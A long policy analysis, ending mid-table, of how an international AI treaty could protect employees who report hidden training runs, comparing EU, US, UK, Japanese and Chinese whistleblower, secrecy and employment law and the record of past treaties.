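The directive lets workers report directly to a national authority. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days, unless the worker asks it not to or a reply would risk revealing the worker's identity. It must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Governments should encourage workers to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation.

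The European Commission's AI Office opened a central EU channel for reports about general-purpose AI models in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a model provider, which according to eucrim includes contractors and shareholders as well as employees. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow a report's progress and answer questions without giving a name. Members of the public must use a separate form and identify themselves, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

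Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model and fine its provider, and the tool's users have had legal protection. An engineer in Paris who distrusted French regulators could therefore report to an office that does not answer to the French government.

New York has gone further in asking for reports. On 17 September 2026, its Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) described the state as "actively soliciting" complaints. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the appeal named no company and covered anyone with relevant inside knowledge. It directed workers to a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. James can already pursue poor data security, hacking and fraud, and from 1 January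 2027 she can also sue large developers that break the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. On 17 November, she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue, so a worker who loses a job over a report has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, usually protects a report to a public body only if the employee first made a good-faith effort to notify the employer. Exceptions include cases where there is an imminent and serious danger or where the employee reasonably believes a supervisor would conceal or destroy evidence. An employee who went directly to the portal might qualify for an exception, but would have to prove it after being dismissed.

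California officials may lack the power to act on the reports they receive. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where a company has broken no law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A safety researcher could therefore be fully protected when reporting that a model might help someone build a weapon, but the official who read the report might have no legal basis for stopping the model's release.

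The engineer is in a better position because a false declaration breaks the implementing statute. But the authority still needs technical staff who can read a cluster's logs, and the power to demand the originals before the company deletes them. If a treaty required states to protect reports but not to name an authority that has both, employees would take a risk for little purpose.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

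In confidential reporting, the recipient knows the employee's name and promises to keep it secret, while in anonymous reporting the recipient never learns it. Confidentiality lets an investigator meet the employee, judge how much the employee could have seen, and step in if the company retaliates. But the employee has to trust every official with access to the file not to reveal their name. Anonymity removes that risk. It used to make follow-up questions difficult, but a two-way inbox like the AI Office's largely solves this.

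Anonymity can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because the company may say it did not know who made the report and so could not have punished the engineer for it. The directive makes this defence harder by protecting anonymous reporters whose identity later comes out and requiring the company to prove that it dismissed them for other reasons.

The two model laws differ on confidentiality. The directive forbids disclosing a reporter's identity to anyone but authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, except where the law requires it for an investigation or court case. The Institute for Law & AI finds no comparable rule for SB 53's external channels. An older section of California's Labor Code does require the Attorney General to keep the identity of callers to the state's whistleblower hotline confidential, but only during the initial review.

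SB 53 also allows California officials to forward employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Before forwarding a report, officials must consider a list of risks that does not include the danger to the employee, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Even if the regulator keeps a reporter's name secret, the company can sometimes work out who it was from the facts reported. Suppose 60 people can open the cluster's logs, nine of them looked at the fourth run in the month before the regulator wrote to the company, and two copied the file. The company can find those two in minutes. The US National Security Agency traced a leak this way in 2017. After a news site showed officials a copy of a classified report, an audit found that six people had printed it and that one of them, the contractor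 Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

A careful regulator can make it harder for the company to work out who reported. It could request a year of logs from every developer instead of asking about the fourth run, or it could wait and appear to discover the run at a routine inspection. The engineer could note the run's date and size instead of copying the file. The Institute for Law & AI observes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to find out who reported, but a statute implementing the treaty could include that ban.

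### When the government is behind the violation

All these channels depend on officials wanting to know about the missing run. A government that wants to win an AI race may prefer not to know, and it can be involved in several ways.

| The government's role | What a report to the national authority achieves | What a report to the treaty body could add |
|---|---|---|
| It tolerates the violation: the regulator suspects the truth and does nothing | The regulator files the report; the employee may still win a claim against the company | Pressure on the regulator to explain its inaction |
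| It orders the violation: an official tells the company to omit the run | The report reaches colleagues of the official who gave the order | Evidence that the declaration is false, though handing it over may be a crime |
| It runs the project itself, perhaps at a military site | The report reaches the violator | Perhaps the only warning other governments get, with the greatest danger to the reporter |

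A treaty channel does the most good at the least risk when a government merely tolerates a violation. In that case, the information is probably not classified, and the state has little reason to jail anyone. The treaty could let an employee go to the treaty body if the national authority had not acted within, say, six months.

The EU directive protects a worker who goes directly to the public, including through the press, when an authority may be colluding with the violator. However, it does not affect each state's responsibility for national security or override laws on classified information. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The worker therefore loses the directive's protection in the cases where the government is most likely to be the violator.

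### Classified work

Britain and the United States have similar gaps. Britain's Employment Rights Act does not protect a disclosure if the worker commits a crime by making it, and the Official Secrets Act criminalises many disclosures about defence and intelligence. The US Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence.

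Many of the people on a secret American AI project would be contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing AI that matches humans in every cognitive area. She finds that the National Defense Authorization Act for 2013 gives some protection to contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

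That protection applies only if the contractor reports to a listed recipient, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a manager at the contracting firm. The list does not include a treaty body, and the rules give no new right to disclose classified information. They also exclude reports about the work of intelligence agencies. A separate law protects those agencies' contractors when they report to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but it leaves enforcement to the president, who might have ordered the project being reported.

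Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a formal dissent channel inside such a project, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. The channel might correct a dangerous mistake, but it is untested whether whistleblower law covers people who use such channels. It also would not help other governments, because everyone involved would work for the state that was breaking the treaty.

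### Mordechai Vanunu

Disclosing a secret state weapons programme can go very badly for the person who does it, as the best-known case shows. Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he secretly took dozens of photographs. After losing his job in 1985, he went abroad and told his story to the *Sunday Times* in London. Nuclear experts who examined his evidence for the newspaper concluded that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

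On 30 September 1986, five days before the newspaper published, an Israeli agent posing as a tourist lured him to Rome. Other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage at a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full term, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the government has restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners, and has jailed him again for breaking those restrictions.

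His disclosure did not lead to an inspection. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons did not violate the treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had no right to examine Dimona. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Under an AI treaty, by contrast, a member state's hidden project would be a violation that other members could act on.

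Vanunu's case is limited evidence about treaty whistleblowers, because he made technical details public through a newspaper, whereas an employee with a direct channel could give a treaty body a location and a date. But a government that considered the project vital would probably care little about the difference. Being abroad did not keep Vanunu safe, so asylum for such an employee has to include physical protection.

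### What Chinese law offers informants

China has no single whistleblower statute, but several of its laws encourage people to report wrongdoing. Article 41 of its constitution gives citizens the right to report officials who break the law and forbids retaliation against them. Under Article 254 of the Criminal Law, an official who abuses power to retaliate against someone for reporting can go to prison for up to two years, or up to seven in serious cases. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to cut workers' pay or dismiss them for reporting safety problems.

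The Chinese government also pays for reports. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system of "whistle-blowers" and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations or major hidden risks. Market regulation rules that took effect in December 2021 allow rewards of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), with higher rates for insiders. China might therefore find it easier than its rivals expect to accept a duty to protect employees who report a company to Chinese regulators.

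Reporting to anyone abroad, however, could lead to prosecution. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret, and requires staff in classified posts to get approval before leaving the country. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes people who illegally give state secrets or intelligence to organisations outside China, normally with five to ten years in prison and in the worst cases with life. Article 113 allows the death penalty where the harm is especially grave. The state also rewards citizens who report threats to national security, so a colleague who noticed the engineer contacting a foreign treaty body could receive money for reporting it.

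If China joined the treaty, its lawyers might argue that a report to the treaty body was no longer illegal, but few employees would risk prison on that argument. China would have to write an explicit exception into its secrets laws, and the United States would have to add one to the Espionage Act.

### A direct channel to the treaty body

The superintelligence draft would give informants a direct line to the treaty body. The EU directive already has a smaller version of this, giving people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to a national authority. But a secure website is not enough if the government controls the network. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for private communication do not protect someone whose computer is compromised or who works under video surveillance.

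They propose regular visits instead. The treaty would require each company or state to periodically send relevant employees to a building that the verifier has physically secured, perhaps an office near their workplace. Each employee would stay for the same length of time, whether or not they had anything to report. If 300 people went every quarter, a guard watching the door could not tell one informant from the other 299. At half an hour each, the visits would take 150 working hours a quarter.

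Employees could also check the company's declarations during the visit. In one version, the company loads the documents onto a computer, and representatives of both sides watch the employee from a spot where they can't see the screen or keyboard. The verifier knows that the employee has read the declaration but doesn't see its contents, and the company doesn't learn what the employee looked at. An engineer could then say that the list of runs was incomplete without handing over any files.

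A government could keep the people who know about the violation off the list of visitors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, and testing whether visitors have the knowledge their job requires. Impostors might also reveal the deception. Very large suppliers could send only some of their staff, because the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services each employ around 100,000 people. These measures would not reach a small, loyal team at a military base that other governments did not know about.

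The treaty body also needs the power to follow up on reports. The superintelligence draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and inspectors must get access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the draft has a serious flaw. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret project. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could copy that rule, though it would need a larger council for the vote to be meaningful.

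The draft's requirement to pass all information unfiltered to both governments would also have to change. The treaty body could send them the location of a suspected site but let only a few of its own staff see the informant's identity and any detail that would reveal it.

### Safe passage and asylum

Someone who informs on their government may have to leave the country. The superintelligence draft would have member states provide asylum, travel documents and secure transit. Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, could provide a legal basis, but that it might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. Without one, a government could describe the case as an ordinary prosecution for leaking secrets.

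The convention also defines a refugee as someone already outside their own country. Safe passage is therefore the harder promise to keep, because the state that wants to arrest the informant has to let them reach the airport. Governments sometimes allow this under pressure. In 2012 the Chinese activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and took shelter in the US embassy in Beijing. Within a month, after talks between the two governments, he flew to New York with his wife and children. Chen had no military secrets, however, and a government may be less willing to release an informant who does.

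The United States has admitted people with sensitive knowledge before. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. These programmes served American intelligence and security interests, and China would notice that asylum for AI informants resembles them. A treaty could make asylum look less like recruitment by sending informants to a third country with no frontier AI industry and barring that country's intelligence services from questioning them.

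### Could rivals believe each other's promises?

A promise not to punish informants is hard to check, because a government can disguise the punishment, for example as a tax investigation or a transfer to a distant office. Other states can more easily check whether the government follows agreed procedures. They can read its secrets laws to see whether the exception exists, and record who attends the visits. The verifier can then ask to see anyone who came last quarter but not this one. A government could invent excuses for one or two absences, but a pattern would be suspicious.

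Each side would also worry about abuse. A government might send a loyal employee with a false story to trigger an inspection of an innocent site, or to find out what the verifier already knew. Requiring some independent confirmation before an inspection would limit this, but it would also delay inspections. The visits could also give foreign spies a chance to recruit staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance on what the verifier may ask, so that a company can learn from its own employees whether anyone pressed them for secrets. They also mention using interviewers from third countries.

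With these safeguards, rivals could be reasonably confident that people who report companies would be protected, and somewhat confident where a regulator had ignored the violation. They should expect much less protection for people who report a secret state project. A government willing to break the treaty over such a project would probably also break its promise to the informant, and the staff would know that. The visits would still make cheating harder, because the government would have to hide the project from everyone on the list or trust each of them to lie.

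States could put the two kinds of protection in separate agreements. Every member would agree to protect employees who report companies to its own authorities. The few states with frontier AI projects would negotiate visits, secrecy exceptions and asylum in an additional protocol. If those talks failed, employees would still be protected when they reported a company to a national regulator.

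## How differences in employment law change the protection

Suppose a treaty bars employers from dismissing workers for reporting violations to a national regulator, and every member state copies the ban word for word into its law. A company then dismisses an engineer who reported an undisclosed training run, and says it did so because the engineer kept missing deadlines. Whether the engineer gets the job back, or any money, depends on rules outside the ban, such as who has to prove the reason for the dismissal and how soon the engineer must file a claim.

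### At-will employment and valid reasons

Most American employees work at will, so their employer may dismiss them without giving a reason, unless a law forbids the actual reason. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause for dismissal. An engineer in California who cannot connect the dismissal to the report will usually lose, even if the missed deadlines the company cites were trivial. Proof that the company invented the deadlines would help, but only because it suggests that the real reason was illegal.

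German law starts from the opposite rule. Once a worker has spent six months in a workplace with more than ten employees, the employer can dismiss them only for their conduct, their capacity to do the job or urgent business needs, and must prove the reason. If the company never warned the engineer about deadlines, the dismissal is probably invalid, and the judge need not decide whether the report played any part in it. Japanese courts also treat a dismissal as void unless the employer had objectively reasonable grounds. Britain requires a fair reason too, but only after a qualifying period, which falls from two years to six months in January 2027. Whistleblowers there can bring a claim from their first day.

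The treaty requirement would therefore matter most in the United States. It would still matter in Germany for people whom the general rule on dismissal protects poorly, including new recruits, staff of very small start-ups and senior managers. If a manager has the power to hire and fire, a German court can end their employment at the company's request. The company doesn't have to give grounds, but it must pay severance. It loses that option if the dismissal was void because it was retaliation.

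### Proving the motive

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the weeks before. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies.

The public facts fit both accounts. The timing looks suspicious, but someone who criticises a product can also mistreat a colleague. A court would want to know when the colleague complained, whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of the same thing. Most of that evidence is in the company's files. She might not have a whistleblower claim in California, because the state's general law protects reports of violations but not objections to a lawful product.

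A company can also defend a firing by pointing to its own investigation, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers it fired, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A company can show a judge its investigation report, even if the employee disputes it.

Rules on the burden of proof determine who wins when the judge is unsure. Suppose that, after hearing the evidence, a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that an engineer's report contributed to the dismissal and a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

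- In California the engineer wins. The 60% is enough to show a contributing factor, but the company's 65% falls short of clear and convincing evidence, which means that its defence must be highly probable. Under the ordinary standard, 65% would be enough.
- In Britain the engineer probably loses the whistleblowing claim, because the report must have been the only or principal reason for the dismissal. A claim for ordinary unfair dismissal might still succeed.
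- Under the EU directive's presumption of retaliation, set out in the text of Article 21 on Lexaris, the engineer wins unless the company proves that it had duly justified grounds.

California's rule was uncertain for years, and some courts made employees prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held that the test in section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which is more generous to employees, applies instead (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, 2025). A treaty that said only that "the burden of proof shall shift" could lead to the same dispute in every member state.

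### What retaliation costs a company in California

Lawyers have given very different figures for the penalty under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at $10,000 per violation. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, Greenberg Traurig warns employers of civil penalties of up to $1 million, in a paragraph that also covers employees' right to sue over retaliation.

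Under the statute's text from the California Legislature, the penalty of up to $1 million applies only when a larger developer breaks the reporting and framework rules, which include a ban on false statements. The penalty does not cover retaliation, and the chapter that forbids retaliation sets no fine. A bill analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers had already cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

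The $10,000 comes from the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5. As reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), that section makes an employer liable for up to $10,000 per employee for each violation "of this section", and the money goes to the employee. The Institute's figure is right for someone punished for reporting a breach of law, including a breach of SB 53. But an employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law is protected only by the new chapter. As the two laws are worded, even the $10,000 does not apply to that employee's case, though California's small default penalties for breaches of the Labor Code might.

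The same drafting gap affects the burden of proof. According to Justia, section 98.6 of the Labor Code presumes retaliation if an employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activity, and provides for reinstatement and lost wages. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows that the activities listed in the section include those in Chapter 5, which contains section 1102.5. SB 53's protections are in Chapter 5.1. A cluster engineer who reports an illegal omission can therefore use the 90-day presumption, but a safety researcher who warns of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law probably cannot. Nothing suggests that legislators intended this difference, and they could remove it with a short amendment.

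SB 53's chapter is stronger on court orders. A judge can issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, so a new dispute about its motive can start soon after the employee returns.

The general law also has an exception for an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A company could therefore say it dismissed the engineer for copying the cluster's logs, not for reporting what was in them. SB 53's new chapter has no such exception.

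For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is less than eleven minutes' revenue. The real deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit, in which damages have no fixed cap and the court may make the company pay the employee's lawyers. Retaliation could still cost a larger developer $1 million if its published safety framework promised not to punish people who raise concerns. A dismissal might then count as breaking the framework, which gives companies a reason to leave such promises out.

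### One engineer in four countries

Suppose the engineer has worked for the company for three years, reports the missing run to the national regulator and loses the job six weeks later. Suppose also that the country's whistleblower law covers the treaty's rules. The table shows the main differences in employment law.

| | California | Germany | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One year to complain to the Labor Commissioner; generally three years to sue | Three weeks to challenge the dismissal | Three months, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 extends to six; seven days for interim relief | No fixed deadline to challenge a void dismissal; wage claims lapse after three years |
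| Burden of proof | Engineer shows that the report contributed; company must then meet the stricter standard | Company must justify the dismissal and disprove a link with the report | Company must show its reason once the engineer has produced some evidence of a link | Company must disprove retaliation if it acts within a year of the report |
| Reinstatement | Available, including by temporary order | The job continues in law if the dismissal is invalid | A tribunal can order it, but the company can refuse and pay more | The job continues in law if the dismissal is invalid |
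| Damages | No fixed cap; may include distress and punitive damages | Back pay and financial loss; distress only in serious cases | No cap on lost earnings | Back pay; usually modest sums for distress |
| Sanctions | Up to $10,000, paid to the engineer; a minor criminal fine is possible | Fine of up to €500,000 for the company | Usually none; up to £20,000 for an aggravated breach | Fine of up to ¥30 million for the company; prison or a fine for individuals |

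In California the engineer has time to find a lawyer, who may take the case for a share of the award if it could be large. But the employment contract may require the whole dispute to go to private arbitration. California banned employers from making people give up their right to sue as a condition of a job. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* notes that a court order forbids the Labor Commissioner to enforce that ban against arbitration agreements covered by federal law. The other three countries generally do not let employers impose arbitration in advance on individual employment disputes.

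In Germany the engineer has the best chance of winning without proving the employer's motive, but must challenge the dismissal in court within three weeks. An engineer who spends a month negotiating with the company instead has normally lost. In the labour court of first instance, each side pays its own lawyer, whoever wins. Since both sides dislike uncertainty and few people want to return to a hostile manager, such cases often end in a severance payment.

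The most important British deadline is also the shortest, at seven days. If the engineer applies by then and the tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, the company must take the engineer back or keep paying until the final hearing. The engineer keeps that money even if the claim later fails. This is probably the most useful of the four remedies for someone with rent to pay, but a shocked employee could easily miss the deadline. Each side usually pays its own costs in Britain too.

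The 2025 amendments to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on 1 December 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Hogan Lovells explains that the law now presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of a report, and that a retaliatory dismissal is invalid. The amendments also cover freelancers, void agreements that obstruct lawful reports and forbid unjustified attempts to identify a whistleblower, according to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*. A manager who retaliates can be fined ¥300,000 (about $2,000) or, according to the employment law forecast *FP Forecast 2026*, imprisoned for up to six months.

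The forecast is for whistleblower claims in Japan to rise by 200–300% over two years, but this is a guess, since no court has yet applied the new rules. The presumption and the criminal penalties apply only to dismissal and discipline, so a company might instead transfer the engineer to a distant office and give them nothing to do. The act also protects only reports of a "reportable fact", which Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004) defines by a list. Japan would have to make sure that the treaty's implementing statute was on that list.

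A self-employed contractor would do worse than the engineer in most of these places. California's two laws protect only employees. Germany's whistleblower law covers contractors, but the country's unfair dismissal rules do not, so a contractor could claim damages but could not get the contract back.

### Visas and unvested equity

Even a good national remedy can fail to protect an AI employee's right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues point out that many staff at American frontier companies hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, most commonly the H-1B. An H-1B worker who loses a job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, while a retaliation case can take years. California forbids employers to threaten to report workers to immigration authorities for using their rights, but a fired worker can lose their visa status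 without any such threat, and a state cannot extend a federal visa.

Other countries are only somewhat more generous. Britain normally cuts a sponsored worker's visa to 60 days after the job ends. Germany usually gives holders of an EU Blue Card, a permit for skilled workers, three months to find new work, or six if they have held it for at least two years. Japan can revoke a work-based status if the holder goes three months without doing the work it was granted for, unless they have a good reason.

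Gitau and colleagues want the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act to treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation. A worker who made a credible showing would receive permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The protection would start before the worker had won, which matters because someone who has already left the country gains much less from reinstatement.

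Equity is harder to value than salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% in equity. An award of lost salary alone would replace only about half of such an engineer's pay. The federal bill would double back pay but does not specify whether back pay includes unvested shares. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages, though an employee may be able to recover their value in other ways.

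Suppose the engineer received $1.2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and the company dismisses the engineer after two and a half. The remaining $450,000 stops vesting. If the share price doubles before the trial, the loss is $900,000 at the new price and $450,000 at the old one, and a cautious judge might award nothing because the engineer could have resigned anyway. Senior employees have the most unvested equity and often know the most about a violation. Requiring vesting to continue while the case is pending would avoid some of the guesswork about damages.

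### How often retaliation claims succeed

In the best-known American study, *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions that the US Department of Labor made in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge.

Those figures are relevant to SB 53 because Sarbanes-Oxley has nearly the same burden-shifting rule. Supporters had expected the rule to help many employees win. Moberly found that officials read the law's other conditions strictly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof, so employees often lost before the generous rule could help them.

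The win rate understates how many whistleblowers got something, because companies tend to settle the strongest claims. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that whistleblowers had a favourable outcome in 21% of the complaints that Labor Department investigators completed in the 2007 financial year, mostly through settlements. Those complaints came under many laws besides Sarbanes-Oxley, so the 21% is not directly comparable with the win rate. A settlement may be small, and colleagues rarely learn from it whether the company broke the law.

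For *Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?* (2021), the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, searched for published decisions under the whistleblower laws of 37 countries. They found that employees won about a fifth of the time. Many of the countries had few published decisions or none. That could mean that employers obey the law, that cases settle, or that employees don't trust the courts enough to sue, and the number of decisions doesn't show which.

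None of the three studies shows what would have happened without the law. Some employees who lost probably had weak claims, and the possibility of a lawsuit probably kept some companies from retaliating. But these numbers will give little comfort to an AI engineer deciding whether to report. There is even less evidence from Europe. The European Union's directive calls for yearly figures from member states on reports and investigations, where available, but not on how many retaliation claims succeed.

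### Remedies a treaty could specify

A treaty can protect an engineer who reports a violation without abolishing at-will employment. Abolishing it by treaty would be hard, as an older agreement shows. The International Labour Organization's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissal, and a complaint that the employer broke the law does not count as one. The United States, Germany, Britain and Japan have not ratified it, although all but the United States already require a reason in most cases.

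The convention is more useful as a model of drafting. It lets states choose between putting the burden of proof on the employer and having the court weigh all the evidence, and it accepts compensation where national law does not allow reinstatement. An AI treaty could allow similar choices about courts, legal costs and the form of reinstatement, while fixing the few points that would otherwise defeat most claims:

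- **Burden of proof.** Once a worker shows a report and a later dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Britain would have to drop its "principal reason" test for these cases, and California would have to extend its presumption beyond 90 days and to SB 53's new chapter.
- **Time.** A worker has at least six months to file a claim. Germany would need an exception to its three-week rule.
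- **Interim protection.** A court decides within, say, 30 days whether the claim is likely to succeed. If it is, the worker's pay, vesting and right to stay in the country continue until judgment. Each state could choose whether the worker also returns to the office.
- **Full loss.** Compensation has no cap and includes vested and unvested equity.
- **Access to a court.** No contract signed before the dispute can force the claim into arbitration. In the United States this would take an act of Congress, as would the visa rule.

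The treaty would also need to specify the size of penalties. The EU directive requires states to make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but Germany set a maximum of €500,000, which a large AI company would hardly notice. Gitau and colleagues propose up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company just large enough to count as a larger developer under SB 53, that maximum would be $5 million, or 500 times the penalty under California's general law. Governments might negotiate a lower percentage, but even 0.1% would grow with the company's revenue, unlike a fixed sum.

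## Whether binding international rules have changed national whistleblower law

Even if a treaty specified the burden of proof, time limits and fines, some governments would not write them into law. Several international agreements already ask states to protect whistleblowers, mostly in connection with corruption or employment, and how governments responded is some guide to what they would do under an AI treaty. Loosely worded duties left them free to do little. The EU's detailed directive led every member state to pass a law, but the EU had to take some states to court, and many of the laws are defective.

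### What the agreements require

The table ranks five agreements from the strongest obligation to the weakest.

| Agreement | Operative words | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | States "shall ensure" channels and "shall take the necessary measures" against retaliation | European Commission and Court of Justice, which can impose fines |
| Council of Europe Civil Law Convention on Corruption (1999), Article 9 | Each state "shall provide in its internal law for appropriate protection" | Other member states, through peer review |
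| International Labour Organization (ILO) Convention 158 (1982), Article 5(c) | Certain complaints against an employer "shall not constitute valid reasons for termination" | A committee of experts, which can only criticise |
| UN Convention against Corruption (2003), Article 33 | Each state "shall consider incorporating" protective measures | Other member states, through peer review |
| OECD anti-bribery recommendation (2021) | States should set up "strong and effective legal and institutional frameworks" | Peer review, with no legal duty |

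A government that drafts a whistleblower bill and then drops it has complied with the UN convention. The Council of Europe's Article 9 requires "appropriate" protection but does not define the term, and it covers only employees who report suspected corruption. The ILO's wording is more precise and covers employees who complain about their employer or take part in proceedings against it. But it deals only with dismissal, so it would not help an engineer whose employer withheld shares.

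The OECD recommendation, which covers reports of foreign bribery, is not binding but is more detailed than any of the three treaties. For example, it recommends that states require employers to prove that they did not retaliate. Governments seem more willing to accept detailed provisions when those provisions are not binding.

### What happened after states signed

The UN Convention against Corruption has more than 190 parties. Two other parties review each party's laws and can recommend changes but not impose them. A 2017 study of these reviews by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime found that whistleblower protection varied widely and that many states had no dedicated law. Some relied on witness protection, which may keep whistleblowers safe during a criminal trial but does not get their jobs back.

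The anti-corruption group Transparency International estimates in *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) that around 150 countries have some legal protection for whistleblowers, often just a few clauses in a labour or anti-corruption law. Only about 60 have dedicated and fairly comprehensive laws. Nearly all countries outside the EU have joined the UN convention, but only about a fifth of them have such a law if the 60 include all 27 EU members.

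The EU's members are a better test, because they were bound by the weaker rules before the directive. All of them had joined the UN convention by 2019, yet *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that only eight had comprehensive whistleblower laws before the directive. Poland, Estonia and the Czech Republic had not passed one, even though the Council of Europe's rule that states "shall provide" appropriate protection had bound them for about 15 years. A government in that position could argue that its ordinary rules on unfair dismissal were appropriate protection, and no court had the power to rule otherwise.

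Weaker rules sometimes have an effect. In 2019 OECD reviewers urged Japan to strengthen its whistleblower law, and Japan amended it in 2020 and again in 2025, though it also had domestic reasons. In France, a 2005 law let small firms dismiss new staff without giving a reason during their first two years. In 2008 the country's highest civil court held that this breached ILO Convention 158. French courts can apply some treaties directly, so a worker could rely on the convention despite the law parliament had passed, which a British worker could not have done.

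### How the EU got 27 laws

Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had adopted complete laws and reported them to the European Commission by the directive's deadline of 17 December 2021, according to the Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937 on the protection of persons* (2024). The Commission opened infringement proceedings against the other 24 member states the next month. Eight of them reported complete laws in 2022 and 13 more did in 2023. In March 2023 the Commission took six states to the Court of Justice and asked for fines.

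The Court ruled against Poland in April 2024, ordering it to pay €7 million plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. It ruled on the other five on 6 March 2025, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) sets out:

| State | Lump sum |
|---|---|
| Germany | €34 million |
| Czech Republic | €2.3 million |
| Hungary | €1.75 million |
| Estonia | €500,000, plus €1,500 a day if it still had no complete law |
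| Luxembourg | €375,000 |

Germany's law took effect in July 2023, so the fine comes to about €60,000 for each day it was late. Germany blamed the delay partly on the 2021 election and on a dispute that went to a parliamentary conciliation committee. eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties* reports that the Court rejected both excuses because a state cannot use domestic circumstances to justify missing an EU deadline.

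The European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU* notes that every member state had adopted a law by June 2024. The number of states with a dedicated law rose from eight to 27 in less than five years, and the directive almost certainly caused most of that increase. Some states would probably have acted anyway, since several had passed laws in the years before the directive, but that trend does not explain such a rapid rise.

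### Defects in the national laws

The Commission's 2024 report compares the text of national laws with the directive, article by article. It does not cover how courts apply those laws, and it usually gives no exact count of the states whose laws fall short. Several of the defects it identifies would matter to the engineer who found the missing training run.

| The directive's rule | What the Commission found | What it could mean for the engineer |
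|---|---|---|
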